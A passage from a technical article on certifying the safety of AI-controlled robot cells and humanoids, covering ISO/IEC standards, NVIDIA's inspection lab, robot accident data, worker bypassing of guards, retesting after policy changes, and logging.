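None of these robot standards explains how to assess a neural network. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) addresses the subject and covers three cases: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. The packing cell with an uncredited camera is an example of the second case. As a technical report, TR 5469 describes methods but sets no requirements, so "assessed under TR 5469" does not mean that a product passed a fixed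 test.

Its successor, TS 22440, will go further. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes the second part as guidance on methods and architectures, again including conventional safety functions around a system that uses AI. A third part will contain examples. ISO/IEC closed the vote on that part's committee draft on 11 April 2026, and in June NVIDIA still called the specification "upcoming".

The standard for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1, is at a similar stage. In June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft, a stage normally followed by further votes. It will cover industrial mobile robots that actively balance on legs or wheels. The Machinery Regulation already requires that machines be stable enough not to overturn and that a loss of power not lead to a hazardous situation. A humanoid such as Digit 5 would have difficulty meeting these requirements without a barrier, unless it can always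 sit down before it falls.

### A supplier that inspects the use of its own platform

NVIDIA offers robot makers a quicker way to a certificate. Its Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab has accreditation under ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, from the American accreditation board ANAB. The process has three steps:

1. A robot maker asks the lab to inspect how it has built NVIDIA's safety hardware and software into its product.
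2. NVIDIA's experts compare the product with parts of the platform that have already undergone assessment, then issue an inspection report and certificate.
3. The robot maker takes these to an outside certification company, such as TÜV Rheinland or UL Solutions, which decides on the final certificate.

NVIDIA earns money when robot makers use its platform, so when it inspects how they use it, it has a reason to find that they have done so safely. It also leads the groups working on IEC 61508 and TS 22440, two of the documents assessors may use to judge the platform. Companies that sell products often help write standards because they have the expertise, but it is less usual for one company to supply the platform, inspect its use and lead work on the rules.

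Supporters have two replies. First, Controls, Drives & Automation's *Full-stack safety system for physical AI* (2026) quotes Laurie Locascio, the head of ANSI, who says the accreditation confirms the lab's "competence and impartiality". Second, six outside certification companies issue the final certificate, not NVIDIA, and all six recognise the lab as part of their process.

The strength of the second reply depends on the outside certifier's own checks. NVIDIA promotes the lab by saying that partners needn't re-evaluate the platform from scratch, so the certifier is expected to rely on some of the earlier work. If NVIDIA's inspectors overlook a weakness, the certifier may miss it too, and the same mistake may affect every other product that passes through the lab. The lab has more than 40 member companies, so one oversight could be a common cause of failure in many products, just as a shared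 flaw can make both detectors in a pair fail.

A buyer should therefore ask which tests the outside certifier ran itself, and whether those tests measured how often people go undetected. If the certifier only reviewed NVIDIA's report, the certificate is useful evidence about the computer and its software, but weak evidence about how well the system detects people.

### What accident records show

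In a 2023 study, Larry Layne of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health searched the national census of fatal work injuries and found 41 deaths involving robots between 1992 and 2017. Of these, 83% involved stationary robots. In 78%, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance.

Nathan Sanders, Elif Şener and Karen Chen found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 in the severe-injury reports that American employers must file after an amputation, the loss of an eye or an admission to hospital. Fifty-four involved stationary robots, which mainly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots, which mainly broke legs and feet.

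Both studies probably undercount, because they include only cases in which somebody described the machine as a robot. The injury reports also leave out states that run their own workplace safety programmes. Neither study counted how many hours the robots ran or how often people came near them, so nobody can turn the figures into a failure rate to compare with PL d. The studies also provide almost no evidence about learned policies, which were hardly in commercial use at the time.

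The pattern is still useful for the packing cell. A technician who clears a jam leans over the arm for several minutes, possibly with the protective stop inactive because the cell is in manual mode. The technician needs to cut the arm's power and lock the switch so that nobody else can turn the arm back on. A better person detector would not help in this situation.

### Why people bypass safeguards

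A working protective device gives no protection if someone has disabled it. In 2006 the German accident insurers published a survey of people with safety duties in metalworking companies, who estimated that about 37% of the protective devices on the machines were bypassed permanently or some of the time. The survey is old, covers one industry and relies on judgement instead of inspections. It can't predict the rate for robot cells, but even a small fraction of 37% would be serious.

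If the packing cell's crew bypasses the scanner while people keep entering at the usual rate, and every unprotected entry counts as dangerous, the cell would exceed the PL d limit after about three seconds of bypass a year. If only one unprotected entry in 100 is dangerous, it would take about five minutes. Disabling the scanner for an hour every month would put the cell over the limit in either case, however low the scanner's PFH.

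The German insurers also developed a method for predicting bypassing, and ISO 14119, the standard on interlocks, later adopted it. The designer lists every task at the machine and asks whether people can do it with the protection on. If they can, the designer asks what they would gain by switching it off, such as speed, a better view or fewer interruptions. In the packing cell, picking up a dropped box is probably the task that most tempts workers to switch off the protection, because walking in stops the arm and they then have to go back to the reset button.

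False stops add to the temptation without benefiting the crew. The earlier detector stopped the arm 3.6 times an hour for no reason. If each restart took one minute, the crew would lose 29 minutes of an eight-hour shift. With one false stop every three hours, they would lose less than three minutes. After finding that coats and reflections caused the last 20 unexplained stops, people will probably also assume the same of the next one and restart the arm without looking properly.

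The remedy is to remove the cause of each false stop, by moving the coat hook or shielding the reflection, before anyone makes the detector less sensitive. Some tasks do need the protection off, and designers should provide a safe way to do them. The European Union sets four conditions for a mode in which a machine runs with a protective device disabled:

- The machine must block all its other control modes.
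- Hazardous movements must continue only while somebody holds down a control.
- The machine must run only in reduced-risk conditions, for example at low speed.
- Nothing that acts on the machine's sensors may set off a hazardous movement.

The last condition appears to exclude a learned policy, because the policy acts only in response to its cameras. In this mode, the technician should switch off the policy and move the packing arm directly with a hand-held control. If a machine cannot meet all four conditions, it needs other protective measures to make the area safe.

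### Which tests to repeat after a change

The packing cell will not stay as it was on the day of approval. The owner therefore needs one person who must agree to every change, a record of the software versions before and after it, and a list of the assumptions behind the original approval. That person compares the change with the list and decides which tests to repeat:

| Change | What it can affect | What to repeat |
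|---|---|---|
| Policy | Loads, jams, how often people enter | Interruptions and restarts at many points in the task, a check of the speed and reach limits, a count of false stops |
| Detector network or threshold | Misses and false stops | The full miss test if the detector has credit. Otherwise, proof that it still cannot cancel a stop, and a count of false stops |
| Gripper or heavier boxes | Stopping time, reach, severity of a blow | The slowest stop, the separation distance, the risk assessment |
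| Lighting | What the camera detects | Staged entries in the new light, the camera's input checks |
| Layout | Ways in, blind spots, the camera's background | Walking, reaching and crawling in from every side, the view from the reset button |
| Safety controller's program | Every stop | Every safety function, from sensor to standstill |

Some changes happen without anyone deciding to make them. If worn brakes lengthen the packing arm's stopping time from 0.30 to 0.36 s, the required separation grows from 1.22 to 1.35 m. The owner should measure the stopping time regularly, even if nobody has modified the cell.

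The law covers a narrower set of changes. Under the Machinery Regulation, a hardware or software change is a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not plan for it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it makes certain further protective measures necessary, such as a new guard that requires a change to the safety control system. Anyone who makes a substantial modification professionally takes on the manufacturer's duties and must assess the machine again.

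Retraining the camera network could double its miss rate without requiring any new guard, so the retraining might not count as a substantial modification. The owner must still repeat the miss test if the detector is credited with reducing risk, because the old result was measured on a different network. If the detector has a type-examination certificate, its maker must also tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance.

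### Replacing the policy without starting again

Developers may want to update a learned policy every few weeks. A full approval each time would be impractical, and it is unnecessary if the original safety case assumed nothing about the policy. For example, the packing cell's separation distance depends on the arm's top speed, its stopping time, the sensor's delay and the speed of people, but not on how the policy chooses its movements. The calculation already allows for an arm that heads straight for the person at 1 m/s, so a new policy can't do anything worse as long as a safety-rated function enforces the speed limit.

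The manufacturer should therefore describe policy updates in the original documentation, along with the limits that every future policy must stay within. An update within those limits is then a planned change. If the policy runs on the supplier's servers, the contract should require the supplier to give notice before changing it, because the owner can't repeat even the short tests for an update they don't know about.

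The argument fails when the safety case relied on the old policy's habits without saying so:

- The old policy never moved faster than 0.5 m/s, so the designer measured the stopping time at that speed, but no safety function enforces it.
- The new policy swings boxes instead of setting them down. A box that slips out at 1 m/s from a height of 1 m lands about 45 cm further on, and the separation distance does not include flying boxes.
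- The new policy jams more often, so people enter 30 times an hour instead of ten. A fully credited camera may then miss only one entry in 30 million.
- The designer assumed that one miss in 100 leads to contact, based on simulations of the old policy's movements.
- The new policy uses the same vision model as the camera detector, which adds a common cause of failure.

A filter such as PACS works on the policy's planned actions, so the developer has to test it again if a new policy sends those actions in a different format or at a different rate. This affects the cell's approval only if the approval relies on the filter to reduce risk.

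For a humanoid, the developer will usually have to revisit the safety case when the policy changes, because whether the robot can stop safely depends on its posture when the stop begins. A policy that makes the robot lean further or take longer steps could raise the share of states from which it cannot stop safely above the 28% in Sun and colleagues' simulated task, even with the same stop function. The developer would have to measure the stops again for each new policy, or restrict the robot to postures from which it can always stop safely.

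### What to log and when to act

The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to make some logging possible. Machines must record changes to their safety software and keep the record of uploaded versions for five years. Systems with self-evolving behaviour must also record data on their safety decisions and keep it for one year. The purpose of both logs is to let authorities check compliance, so an owner who wants to prevent accidents needs a fuller log:

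| Event | What it may reveal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner detects someone and the camera does not | A miss, or a pallet truck | Review the images and count confirmed misses |
| The camera detects someone and the scanner does not | A person reaching over the scanner's plane, or a false alarm | Look for a gap in the protection |
| The arm stops later than planned | Worn brakes or an overloaded computer | Stop using the cell until somebody finds the cause |
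| Somebody bypasses or mutes a device | A task that the design does not allow for | Ask the crew why, then change the design |
| The same false stop happens repeatedly | A reflection, an object or a badly placed field | Remove the cause |
| Somebody restarts the arm within seconds of a stop | A crew that no longer checks the area | Look at false stops first, then at training |

Workers should also be able to report close calls without fear of punishment, because a sensor can't record a person it failed to detect. Since the log contains images of people at work, the owner has to limit who can see those images and for how long. Workers who suspect that the cameras are being used to measure their performance have another reason to cover them.

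One confirmed miss gives far more evidence about the camera's miss rate than a long clean record. Suppose the maker claims that the camera misses one entry in ten million. If that were true, the chance of a miss in the first 1,000 hours, or 10,000 entries, would be only one in 1,000. A miss in that period is therefore strong evidence that the claim is wrong, at least for this cell. A year of round-the-clock running without a miss shows only that the rate is below about one in 29,000 entries, at 95% confidence.

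If a credited detector misses a person, the owner should stop relying on it at once. The scanner can take over if it covers every way in. Otherwise the arm has to stay off whenever people can enter. The reviewers save the images, sensor data and software versions, restage the situation with the arm switched off, and check whether another layer would also have failed. If 500 cells run the same network, they all have the same weakness, so the maker has to warn the other owners without waiting for a fix.
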